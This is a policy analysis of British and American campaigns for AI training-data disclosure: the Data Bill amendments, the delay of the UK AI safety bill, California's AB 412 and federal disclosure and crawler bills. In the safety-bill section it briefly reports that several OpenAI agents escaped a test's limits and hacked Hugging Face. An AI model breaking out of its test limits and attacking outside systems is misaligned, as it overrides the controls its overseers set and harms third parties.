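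Some peers suspected that the government was protecting American companies for the sake of relations with Washington. Russell quoted a February 2025 speech in which Vice-President JD Vance said the US would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology firms. Other peers asked how much weight ministers had given to American concerns, and whether the US trade deal had any side agreement. One said he had asked two days earlier and received no answer. Concern for relations with Washington could explain the government's reluctance, but so could its openly stated wish to attract AI investment.

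AI safety came up only in passing. On 4 June a peer cited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's fear of creating "a competitor to human beings", then applied it to artists who would lose control of their royalties. None of the amendments would have required information about dangerous capabilities, tests or incidents. Kidron worked closely with small British AI companies, and said that they and creators faced the same unfair competition from large developers that did not pay for data.

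### Sections 135 to 137

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 imposes three duties on the government and none on AI developers. Section 135 requires an economic impact assessment of the policy options. Section 136 requires a report on the use of copyright works to develop AI systems, covering developers' access to data, transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement. Section 137 requires a progress statement to Parliament. Ministers had to publish the report and the assessment within nine months of the Act's passing (Hogan Lovells (2025)).

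The campaign probably deserves some credit for these duties, but the later votes in the Lords added little to them. Before peers voted on 49D, the government had already put the report and the impact assessment in the bill, with a 12-month deadline. On 2 June Jones offered to publish them three months sooner, add enforcement and AI training abroad to the topics covered, and make a progress statement after six months. The Commons wrote these promises into the bill that month. Kidron said the changes were welcome but did not "add up to a real change", and that she had first heard of them in the debate.

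The government kept to the timetable, and in late 2025 it held working groups that brought creative companies and AI developers together. According to the government's record, participants at the 2 December session discussed what legal transparency duties might contain, such as summaries of training data and information about crawlers. The BBC, Creative UK and Sony Music Entertainment attended. Ministers had refused to commit to any such duty six months earlier.

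Ministers published the progress statement on 15 December. In January 2026 Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, said the priority was to get the policy right and "not legislate prematurely" (Parallel Parliament, *Copyright*, 2026).

### The March 2026 report

The government published its report and impact assessment on 18 March 2026, at the end of the nine months allowed. It had received 11,520 responses to its consultation, 10,110 of them through an online form and the rest by email. Most came from rightsholders and the creative industries, with a smaller but significant number from the technology sector. According to the December progress statement, 88% of those who answered online wanted licences in all cases, 7% wanted no change, and 3% supported the opt-out that ministers preferred.

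Many respondents repeated or adapted template letters from campaign groups, so the totals show how well the creative side had organised rather than what the public thought. The opt-out had few supporters among developers either. Some AI companies and researchers told the government that it would be more restrictive than the rules in other countries, and so would not attract developers to train models in the UK.

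The government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option without choosing another. It cited the strength of feeling in the consultation, a lack of evidence, and rapid changes in the industry and in other countries. The impact assessment could not establish how much AI investment a change in copyright law would bring to the UK. Officials also expected most training to take place in whichever countries had the most permissive laws, some of which were still the subject of lawsuits.

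The government agreed that more transparency would help rightsholders assert their rights, but decided only to develop best practice with industry and watch how rules worked elsewhere. This approach resembled the industry-led commitments that technology companies had asked for, although the government said the results would inform any future legislation. The government also announced a review of how creators can control their work online and a taskforce on labelling AI content. It planned to consult on digital replicas, and proposed to remove copyright protection from computer-generated works that have no human author.

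### What the campaign blocked

The campaign's clearest success was stopping the proposed opt-out. Developers' doubts and the lack of evidence also counted against it, but ministers already knew the evidence was thin when they favoured it in December 2024. The main change since then was the scale of the opposition in the consultation, the press and Parliament.

Because so much AI training happens abroad, the success may matter most as a precedent, and campaigners have already cited it to Australia. The question remains open in the UK because the government has said it will consider other approaches.

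The campaign did not obtain disclosure. Amendment 49B would have required ministers to publish draft regulations by June 2026. Amendment 49F would have required a draft bill that same month, based on the date the government published its report, and 49D would have required regulations by September. Ministers published no timetable for deciding whether to introduce a disclosure duty, so the peers who suspected delay in 2025 were largely right.

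Creative groups may have given up some disclosure by rejecting Option 3, which included transparency measures. They are unlikely to regret this, because the measures came with permission to train on their work. When the EU combined an opt-out with a general summary, many of the same industries called the result a betrayal.

Blocking the exception was easier than obtaining disclosure because the government could satisfy the exception's critics by doing nothing. Disclosure required ministers to write rules, pay for enforcement and face objections from companies whose investment they wanted. The Lords could repeatedly force the government to reconsider, but could not make ministers adopt a policy they did not want.

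### The position in late 2026

Campaigners tried again after Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026. In August, Keeley's (2026) *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* called on him to act. Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament published in April, asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain's *Writers and AI* encouraged members to sign it. The petition passed the 10,000 signatures that require a government reply, but it had only 10,463 when the reply appeared, far below the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

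The government replied on 27 August that it was still considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. Its review would decide whether there was "an appropriate role for government", and could consider a legal duty. The reply gave no timetable. It came from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, one of several departments with a possible claim to the subject. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, was by then in the Cabinet Office. In a September letter to another committee about AI regulation, Narayan (2026) named public safety and security as the overriding priority and did not mention copyright. Murray, the minister for the creative industries, was in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

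In ALCS's *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee that scrutinises Murray's department, had called the depth and breadth of creators' concerns striking. On 13 October, in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked Murray which minister and department were responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would open the consultation on digital replicas it had planned for the summer, and whether it still expected an interim report on labelling in the autumn. Finally, she asked when it would publish the review of creators' control over their work, including best practice on transparency.

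Dinenage requested answers by 30 October. No published reply had been found by early December, so it was still unclear who in the government would decide whether AI developers must disclose their training data.

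## Copyright and the delay of the UK's AI safety bill

The UK's AI safety bill was already late when peers were arguing over training data in 2025. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws. More than two years later they had not introduced such a bill, as Rough (2026) noted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing.

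For part of the delay, ministers planned to regulate safety and copyright in a single bill. If the copyright dispute delayed that bill, creative groups and safety advocates were rivals, intentionally or not.

### The short bill

The government first planned a short bill that would have made frontier developers submit their models for testing. The AI Security Institute, which Rishi Sunak's government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, could have done this work. It already tests models before and after release, but only with the developers' agreement. As the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. A testing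 duty would have dealt with the first problem, access before release.

In early 2025 ministers delayed the bill, reportedly to align with Donald Trump's new administration. The consultation on a copyright opt-out was already open, but ministers had not yet decided to combine copyright with AI safety, so copyright is a poor explanation for this first delay.

### The decision to combine safety and copyright

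On 7 June 2025 The Guardian reported that proposals to regulate AI had been delayed by at least a year as ministers planned a larger bill. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would cover safety, AI's use of copyrighted material and other concerns. It would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which several of the newspaper's sources expected in May 2026.

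The story appeared three days after the Lords insisted on their final disclosure amendment to the Data Bill and three days before the Commons rejected it again. Ministers had argued throughout that the bill was the wrong place for copyright, and according to Pinsent Masons, MPs agreed that new copyright law for AI needed its own legislative process. A comprehensive AI bill gave ministers another place to deal with the issue. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that they combined copyright with AI regulation partly to end the rebellion.

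Neither creative groups nor safety advocates are known to have asked for a joint bill. Kidron and her supporters had tried to amend the Data Bill because they did not want to wait for later legislation. When the Creative Rights in AI Coalition later suggested that a future AI bill might cover transparency, it wanted ministers to rule out a copyright exception first. That would have settled the most divisive question before the bill reached Parliament, whereas Kyle's plan left it to be settled with the rest of the bill.

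A joint bill could have helped safety advocates. Rightsholders had just won large majorities in the Lords, and their support might have been enough to pass a testing duty over opposition, much as creative organisations helped to defend the whole EU AI Act in early 2024. But the EU's copyright clause referred to opt-out rules adopted in 2019, and members of the European Parliament added it to a bill already well under way. Kyle's bill would have needed a new British copyright policy, which two governments had already failed to find. In 2023 the Conservatives backed away from plans to make copyright law friendlier to AI developers, and their attempt to broker a voluntary code between technology companies and rightsholders collapsed the following year.

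Ministers chose to make the safety bill depend on the copyright dispute. If they had accepted amendment 49D in May 2025, they would have had to write disclosure rules under the Data Bill, and a short testing bill could have gone ahead without those rules.

### How the joint bill lapsed

The main evidence that copyright then held up the bill is a *Financial Times* report of March 2026, whose fullest public account is PYMNTS's *UK Government Delays Planned AI Copyright Reforms After Creative Industry Backlash* (2026). Officials told the newspaper that they no longer expected an AI bill in the May King's Speech, and that any legislation might be delayed until the following year. The consultation had not produced strong support for any option, and one person familiar with the government's plans said, "Copyright is going to be kicked down the road."

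In this account, officials explain why they were postponing copyright reform, and the AI bill is delayed along with it. They do not mention testing frontier models. The account does not show whether the safety clauses were ready and waiting for a copyright policy or ministers had already lost interest in them.

Ten days later the government published its copyright report without choosing a new policy. Alastair Shaw, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told the Law Gazette that he expected no concrete copyright legislation until the end of 2026 at the earliest. A bill that had to include copyright was therefore very unlikely to appear before 2027.

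The King's Speech of 13 May covered neither subject. A lack of parliamentary time does not explain the omission, because Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* counted 37 bills. Joe Jones's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026) lists cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition among their subjects. Although the government had promised in 2024 to impose new duties on AI developers, one of the bills, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would give a legal basis to "sandboxes", schemes that temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses can test products, including AI.

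Keir Starmer was also facing what Jones called his sternest political test, and Kyle had moved to another department the previous September. After Andy Burnham replaced Starmer, the government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been drafting the bill. By September 2026 the plans for a safety law had reportedly lapsed.

MPs had new reasons to ask for a bill that summer. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still considered companies' voluntary commitments sufficient or was considering new legal requirements. On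 23 September Narayan told Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not say whether these included a bill.

### Copyright as a reason not to legislate

Narayan was more forthcoming at Labour's party conference. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) examined the claim in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* for openDemocracy.

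John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed work in the UK is unlikely to be committing a crime but risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, so the law makes training in Britain expensive without forbidding it.

Even if Narayan were right about copyright, the argument would fail as a case against a safety bill. British hospitals, banks and criminals mostly use models trained in the US or China, and copyright law does not require anyone to check whether those models are dangerous. The 2024 bill was meant to make developers submit their models for testing, which is different from making models hard to train in the UK.

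Narayan's remark is still the clearest sign of rivalry in the British record, because a minister cited copyright as a reason not to pass a safety law. The rivalry is odd, however, because creative groups had defended existing copyright law for their own reasons, and the minister then presented their success as a substitute for the kind of safety regulation that the head of the Society of Authors called for that autumn.

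### The November inquiry

Byrne's committee took up AI safety separately from copyright. In September it published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to appear before it. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists likely questions on compulsory testing before release, incident reporting and competition that might weaken safety standards, but none on copyright.

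The committee held its hearing on 13 October. According to the witness list, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the first panel was Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the researcher Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution. Executives from the four companies followed, then the head of the AI Security Institute and two senior civil servants. No creative organisation gave oral evidence that day, but one may have sent written evidence, which the list does not cover.

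The committee launched the wider inquiry the next day and said it would also assess protections proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It identified ten gaps, including no legal right for officials to examine models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a model's release. The right to examine models is roughly what Labour had planned to provide in 2024.

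None of the ten gaps concerns training data. The committee recommended a "digital rights framework" with protections and remedies, which could in principle help people whose voices or faces AI systems imitate, but its summary mentioned neither performers nor copyright. It also wanted the government to explain how existing and new laws on AI would work together. Coordinating laws this way is less demanding than Kyle's approach, because one law does not have to wait for another.

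### What the government now intends

Ministers began to take legal powers in October, though not through an AI bill. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" while relying on technical expertise as well as law. The government also announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and was planning changes to legislation, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

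On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the aim was to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would allow the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall under the rules as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

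Smith objected that the government had added such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine them. Her complaint is fair. The clause is narrower than the 2024 plan in one respect, because it regulates developers to protect the security of essential services. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not obviously fall under the rules, and much depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

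The clause includes no deal on copyright. Ministers wanted powers over AI developers quickly, so they used a bill that was already before Parliament, as Kidron had tried to do with the Data Bill, without waiting to settle the copyright question. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already gives them separate powers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but according to Rough, they had not used those powers by October.

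Burnham set out his wider plans on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs and published his *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). The AI Security Institute had just warned him that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office listed four "guardrails" for international agreement: human control, openness about risks with prompt incident reporting, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on these lines during its 2027 G20 presidency.

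Several of Burnham's principles resemble the committee's proposals, as Byrne pointed out to him. But Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, whereas the committee wanted legal duties. His openness guardrail covers what developers know about risks, so it would give creative groups no information about training data. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the cyber bill, but he did not announce a frontier AI bill.

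The next day, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reported that Labour was still refusing to commit to new AI laws. On 4 December, PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reported that the technology committee's chair had called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption. Two days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on BBC television that he rejected compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone. The cyber clause is compatible with his position only if ministers see it as a narrow or reserve power.

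### What caused the delay

Alignment with Washington is the best explanation for the first delay, and Reynolds's argument of December 2026 suggests that dependence on American companies still matters. However, the public evidence comes mostly from unnamed sources, and no published document shows an American official asking Britain to drop the bill. British ministers may have held back without being asked. If alignment with Washington explains the delay, Britain should also have become bolder as American attitudes changed. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told the Liaison Committee that people in the leading labs now thought intervention necessary, and he borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump. But a week later his government declined to require testing.

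Growth policy is hard to separate from American pressure, because the investment and the models that ministers want come largely from American companies. Growth policy explains the May 2026 King's Speech better than copyright does, since a government waiting only for a copyright policy had no need to promote looser rules in the meantime. It is less clear how much a testing law would harm growth. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI showing that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The four-percentage-point gap between the UK and the much more heavily regulated EU is a rough guide to how much regulation affects releases, and it is smaller than Reynolds's warning might suggest.

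The change of prime minister can explain why the unfinished bill disappeared in the summer of 2026, when its department and original sponsor had gone, but not the delays in 2025. It also becomes a weaker explanation each month that Burnham's government declines to revive the plan, especially as he gave the AI minister a seat in cabinet.

The case that copyright delayed the bill is strongest for the period between June 2025 and the spring of 2026. The parliamentary session that began in 2024 was still running, but ministers gave up the chance to introduce the short safety bill in it by moving safety into a larger bill for the next session. They then failed to agree on the larger bill's copyright provisions. The dispute delayed safety legislation by about a year if ministers would otherwise have introduced the short bill, but they had already put it off for a different reason. Since the autumn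 of 2026, ministers have taken up safety separately from copyright and still refused a general testing duty, so dropping copyright was not enough to revive the short bill.

Internal papers could distinguish between these explanations. If officials had finished a draft of the short bill by June 2025, and ministers stopped it only when they decided to add copyright, the case for rivalry would be much stronger. If Kyle's department had stopped work on the testing clauses months earlier, copyright would look more like a convenient reason for a decision already made. The department's request for a place in the 2026 King's Speech, and ministers' reasons for refusing it, would show whether the safety half of the bill was still under consideration in March. Letters between ministers and American officials or AI companies would test the explanation based on Washington.

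Departments are unlikely to release many of these papers soon, because freedom of information law lets them withhold documents about policymaking. Select committees do not have to wait for the papers, and Byrne or Onwurah could ask Kyle in public whether he had a testing bill ready when he decided to add copyright to it.

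## Disclosure bills in California and Congress

In 2025, while British peers were trying to add a disclosure duty to the Data Bill, American creative groups were asking California and Congress for one. In the US, the fair use defence may already let developers train on copyrighted work without a licence. Until higher courts decide how far the defence covers AI training, creative groups want disclosure mainly so that they can sue developers or persuade them to pay for a licence.

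At present a rightsholder usually has to sue to find out what a developer used, because discovery, in which each side of an American lawsuit can make the other hand over relevant documents, begins only after someone files a case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026), an analysis of one of the disclosure bills, explains why this is hardest on little-known artists. An artist who sues over an AI image that resembles their work must show that the developer copied the work or had access to it. Courts accept that a widely distributed work was accessible, but an illustrator with a small following needs other evidence.

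The authors' suit against Anthropic shows how valuable such evidence can be. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion over its downloading of more than seven million books from pirate sites, not over the training. How a developer obtained a work can therefore matter more than whether it used the work for training. Disclosure would do less to fill the gap in the case against Meta, where the authors lacked evidence of market harm, because a list of training data does not show lost sales.

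The main bills differ most in who would receive the information.

| Bill | Introduced by | Who learns what | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 (California, 2024) | Jacqui Irwin | The public: a summary of the training datasets | None of its own | In force since January 2026 |
| AB 412 (California, 2025) | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | A rightsholder who asks: which of their registered works the developer used | $1,000 a day, or actual losses if greater | Dead |
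| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act (Congress, 2024) | Adam Schiff | The Copyright Office, for a public database: a summary of copyrighted works used | At least $5,000 | Expired in January 2025 |
| TRAIN Act (Congress, 2024 and 2025) | Peter Welch, joined by Marsha Blackburn in 2025 | A rightsholder with a subpoena: the training records | Court presumes that the developer copied the work | Not passed |
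| CLEAR Act (Congress, 2026) | Adam Schiff and John Curtis | The public, through a database: copyrighted works used | Legal recourse for rightsholders | Not passed |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (Congress, 2026) | Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis; Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján in the Senate | A website's operator: a crawler's identity and purpose | Up to $53,000 per violation | Not passed |

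### California's general disclosure law

AB 2013 requires developers to publish documentation about the training data of any generative AI system that they have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offer to Californians. Three of the twelve required items are clearly useful to rightsholders: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Other items cover personal information, collection dates, any cleaning or processing, and the use of synthetic data.

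People with no copyright claim can also use much of this information. Someone worried about their personal information can see whether the developer discloses training on any, and an evaluator can check whether a test was already online when the developer collected its data. The law does not require developers to say whether they removed dangerous technical material. It also exempts systems built solely for security, for operating aircraft, or for national defence if only a federal body can use them.

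Creative groups do not seem to have led the campaign for AB 2013. The Judiciary Committee credits the law to Irwin and mentions no creative sponsor, whereas it names three for AB 412. This is weak evidence, since a brief note on an earlier law would not normally list its supporters. But the contents of AB 2013 also suggest that it is a general transparency measure rather than a copyright one.

California's disclosure law does little for novelists, because a developer can truthfully state that its datasets include copyrighted material without identifying any books. The law has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on the state's general ban on unfair business practices. xAI has sued to overturn the disclosure law.

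### What AB 412 would have required

In California, an outside group that proposes a bill or leads the campaign for it is called its sponsor and often helps draft it. The sponsors of AB 412 were SAG-AFTRA, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Concept Art Association, which represents artists who design films and games. They launched the bill with Bauer-Kahan in March 2025. According to SAG-AFTRA, its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, said at the launch that companies should not be able to harvest others' intellectual property "in the dark".

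The final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026) would have required a developer to put a request form on its website, where rightsholders would supply proof of identity and the Copyright Office registration numbers of their works. The developer would have had 30 days to search its training data for exact or substantially similar copies, allowing for changes such as cropping or a new file format, and to send back a list. Each further day of delay would have counted as a separate violation, but a developer that answered within 30 days of receiving notice of a lawsuit would have owed nothing.

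Like Kidron's amendment 49D, the bill would have given information only to copyright owners. It would have required developers to search the datasets and records they still held but not to keep any, a gap its opponents seldom mentioned. A company that deleted a dataset after training could have truthfully reported that it found nothing.

The bill's listed supporters were mostly workers and their allies, including the Writers Guild of America West, illustrators' and photographers' associations, the state's labour federation, the California Democratic Party and more than 23,000 individuals. The RIAA and the Motion Picture Association were not listed, perhaps because large companies can afford to sue and negotiate for themselves, though neither association is known to have opposed the bill. The main safety groups were not listed either.

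### The case against AB 412

More than 30 organisations opposed the bill. Most represented technology companies or business in general, but Creative Commons, Re:Create, Library Futures and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also objected.

Joe Mullin of the foundation argued in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that developers could not comply because the bill required information that often does not exist. He has a point about pictures and recordings, since Copyright Office records give a work's title and owner but rarely include a copy that software could compare with a dataset. However, the bill let developers ask applicants for anything else they reasonably needed, except a copy good enough to train on. A small, low-quality image would probably have satisfied both conditions, and developers already compare files in a similar way to remove duplicates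 from their data. The cost would still have been a greater burden for a small company than for Google.

Business groups made a weaker argument about lawsuits, warning that thousands of people could claim to own a copyrighted work as soon as they commented on a web page. But the bill covered only works registered or indexed with the Copyright Office, plus certain old sound recordings, so an ordinary commenter would have had no claim. This limit would also have excluded many illustrators and photographers, who often do not pay to register their work.

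The same groups argued that AB 2013 had made AB 412 unnecessary, and objected to a "state-compelled prelitigation discovery regime". That description is fair, and the sponsors would have seen such a regime as the bill's merit. In a letter for the foundation, Alajaji (2026) cited the many pending lawsuits as proof that copyright holders were "neither powerless nor unprotected". The committee replied that developers are some of the world's wealthiest companies and that many artists cannot consider suing them. Class actions, such as the one against Anthropic, partly answer the committee's point because individual authors can share the cost, but someone must first have enough evidence to start one.

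The more serious objection was that federal copyright law overrides any state law that creates an equivalent right. At a hearing at Stanford University in December 2025, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson said that half a dozen colleagues she had consulted expected a court to strike the bill down, according to Politico Pro's *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over*. Bauer-Kahan disagreed. "The companies are going to sue on any bill I do," she said.

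The Judiciary Committee thought the bill could survive the explicit ban on equivalent state rights, because it neither stopped developers from training on protected works nor made them pay. The committee was less sure about implied preemption, under which a state law fails if it obstructs the purposes of a federal one. Congress has already given rightsholders the power to subpoena information before suing in certain piracy cases, so a court might infer that states cannot add another such power. The federal appeals court that covers California has set no clear test.

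### How AB 412 died

The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, but it stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee that summer. Legislators carried it over to the second year of their session. Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, called the delay a victory for innovation. The hearing at Stanford was meant to help revive the bill. Bauer-Kahan said OpenAI was the only company willing to attend, and that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had not replied to their invitations.

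In June 2026 she accepted amendments that "significantly narrow the bill" by removing prescriptive technical language, she told senators, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The Senate's privacy committee then passed the bill 6 to 2. Artists filled the room and the corridor outside for the Judiciary Committee hearing on 23 June, one of them recalled in *Standing Strong* (2026). That committee approved the bill 12 to 0.

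The bill next went to the Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills will cost the state. On 3 August the committee placed it on the "suspense file", a list of bills decided together at a single hearing, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. Ten days later the committee declined to release it. The hearing was the last chance for bills to leave the fiscal committees before the session ended, and the California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update* described those left behind as "effectively dead".

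The committee gave no public reason. LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI manipulated prices*, reporting on an earlier round, described the process as secretive and noted that committees kill many bills this way without explanation. Cost is an unconvincing reason, since the Legislature's summary had marked AB 412 as not needing fiscal review. Legal doubts are possible, but the senators responsible for legal questions had just backed the bill unanimously. Broad business opposition is the most likely cause, though nothing on the record proves it.

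There is no sign that the bill competed with safety legislation. In the same two-year session, the legislature passed SB 53, the frontier safety law, which gives state officials reports of critical safety incidents. It did not pass the artists' bill, which would have given them a list of their works. Safety advocates had not needed that bill to pass, and its failure did them no visible harm.

### The training bills in Congress

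Preemption limits only the states, so a federal law would avoid that problem. Schiff made the first attempt in April 2024, as a member of the House. His Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act would have required anyone who built or significantly altered a training dataset for generative AI to send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in it at least 30 days before the AI system reached the public. Unions and music organisations endorsed the bill, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

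Adam Schiff returned to the idea as a senator in February 2026, when he and Curtis, a Republican from Utah, introduced the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act, or CLEAR Act. *WHAT THEY'RE SAYING* (2026), from Schiff's office, quotes a music licensing company that calls the bill "revised and strengthened". In the same document, the Music Artists Coalition welcomes the bill's public database of works used in training, and the National Music Publishers' Association praises the recourse it would give songwriters when companies fail to provide notice.

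More than 25 groups endorsed the CLEAR Act, including some that often disagree with one another. The RIAA and the American Federation of Musicians both backed it, though the federation sued two of the largest record companies over AI licensing four months later. A public database would suit both, because a session musician could consult it without relying on a label for the information. The Songwriters Guild of America was more guarded, offering "support in principle" and hoping to work on "the best version". The published statements include none from newspaper publishers or film studios.

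A public database could also serve people outside the creative industries. The association of scientific publishers argued that AI tools used in research need to be accurate and open to audit. A safety evaluator could use the database to check whether a model was trained on particular journals, but a list of copyrighted works would leave out public-domain material, including most papers by US government scientists.

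The TRAIN Act would let individual rightsholders seek a developer's training records. Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, first introduced it in 2024 and reintroduced it in July 2025 with Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee who has since drafted a broader federal AI law. A rightsholder who believes in good faith that a developer trained on their work could get a subpoena from a court clerk without first filing a lawsuit. The developer would have to produce records that identify the rightsholder's works. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied them unless it proved otherwise. The European Parliament proposed a similar presumption in March 2026.

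The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards and backs the bill, compares this to the process for internet piracy. The two are similar, but a victim of piracy can usually see the infringing copy online, while an artist whose work a developer used would often have only a suspicion. The process would therefore depend heavily on how courts judged good faith. The information would go to one person at a time, and the subpoena could not be used for safety research.

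Creative groups backed all three bills, but there is no evidence that any group drafted them. The Society of Composers & Lyricists said the CLEAR Act resulted from months of discussions with creators, unions, technology companies, federal agencies and legal experts. This suggests that creative groups had real influence over the text but shared it with the companies the bill would regulate. The AI company Bria, which also endorsed the bill, trains only on licensed content and would gain an advantage if its rivals had to disclose that they did not.

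The pending lawsuits have given legislators a reason to wait. In July 2025 a Senate subcommittee heard five witnesses on AI training. Its chair, Josh Hawley, spoke of the "largest intellectual property theft in American history", and four of the witnesses argued that developers' practices went beyond fair use. The fifth urged senators to let the courts decide first. President Trump has also questioned whether it is practical to make AI companies license what they train on. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the TRAIN and CLEAR Acts if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

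### News publishers and undeclared crawlers

News publishers have a different problem from novelists and musicians. Their work loses value within days, and crawlers constantly return to collect new articles, which chatbots need to answer questions about current events. A list of works in last year's training data is therefore of limited use to a newspaper that wants to know who is copying its articles now.

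Some crawlers ignore robots.txt and disguise themselves as human readers, so sites cannot easily block them or charge their owners. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets 'Bad Bots' That Scrape Websites Without Permission* reported that a quarter of Politico's hosting costs went to managing bots. The Tampa Bay Times said bot traffic made it harder to serve its customers.

The News/Media Alliance wrote the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, according to AdExchanger, which makes the bill the clearest case of a creative group drafting federal AI legislation. Three members of the House introduced it on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) would ban using a bot that does not disclose its identity and purpose, if the way it visits a site is reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" the site's technical or commercial operation. It would also ban deliberately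 disguising a bot as a human for use in connection with generative AI. The stated purpose would have to include whether the bot's owner intended to use the content for training or for retrieval.

The bill avoids the fair use dispute by not addressing copyright. The Federal Trade Commission and state officials would enforce it, and publishers could not sue under it. It would not require crawlers to obey a refusal, so a company could identify itself and then ignore robots.txt. Publishers would benefit because they could block a bot that was honestly identified or offer its owner a licence, and a company that did not identify its bot honestly would risk a large fine.

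More than 300 media representatives lobbied for the bill on Capitol Hill in late September. The News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* offers members talking points and a ready-made editorial to publish, "Stop the Bad Bots to Save the News". The alliance also cites national security, saying that many of the bots come from Russia and China. When Wicker and Luján introduced a Senate version in November, 131 organisations signed a letter supporting it, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* (2026).

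Opposition comes largely from people who depend on crawling for public-interest work. In *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, Bailey and Vartanian (2026) point to the Wall Street Journal, which scraped more than 31,000 financial disclosures and found that many federal officials traded shares in industries their agencies regulated. Bailey and Vartanian, one of whom works at the Internet Archive, add that a company may behave differently if it knows who is watching. They also argue that requiring crawlers to identify themselves burdens the constitutional right to receive information and neither reduces crawler traffic nor pays publishers.

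Their last point is correct, but the first applies more strongly to a New York bill that would let a publisher subpoena a crawler's identity without showing harm. The federal bill bans undisclosed bots only where they are likely to burden a site, which a reporter downloading public records would seldom do. However, the bill does not define a burden on "commercial" operation, and it bars the commission from clarifying the term through regulations. A company could argue that an embarrassing investigation had burdened its business.

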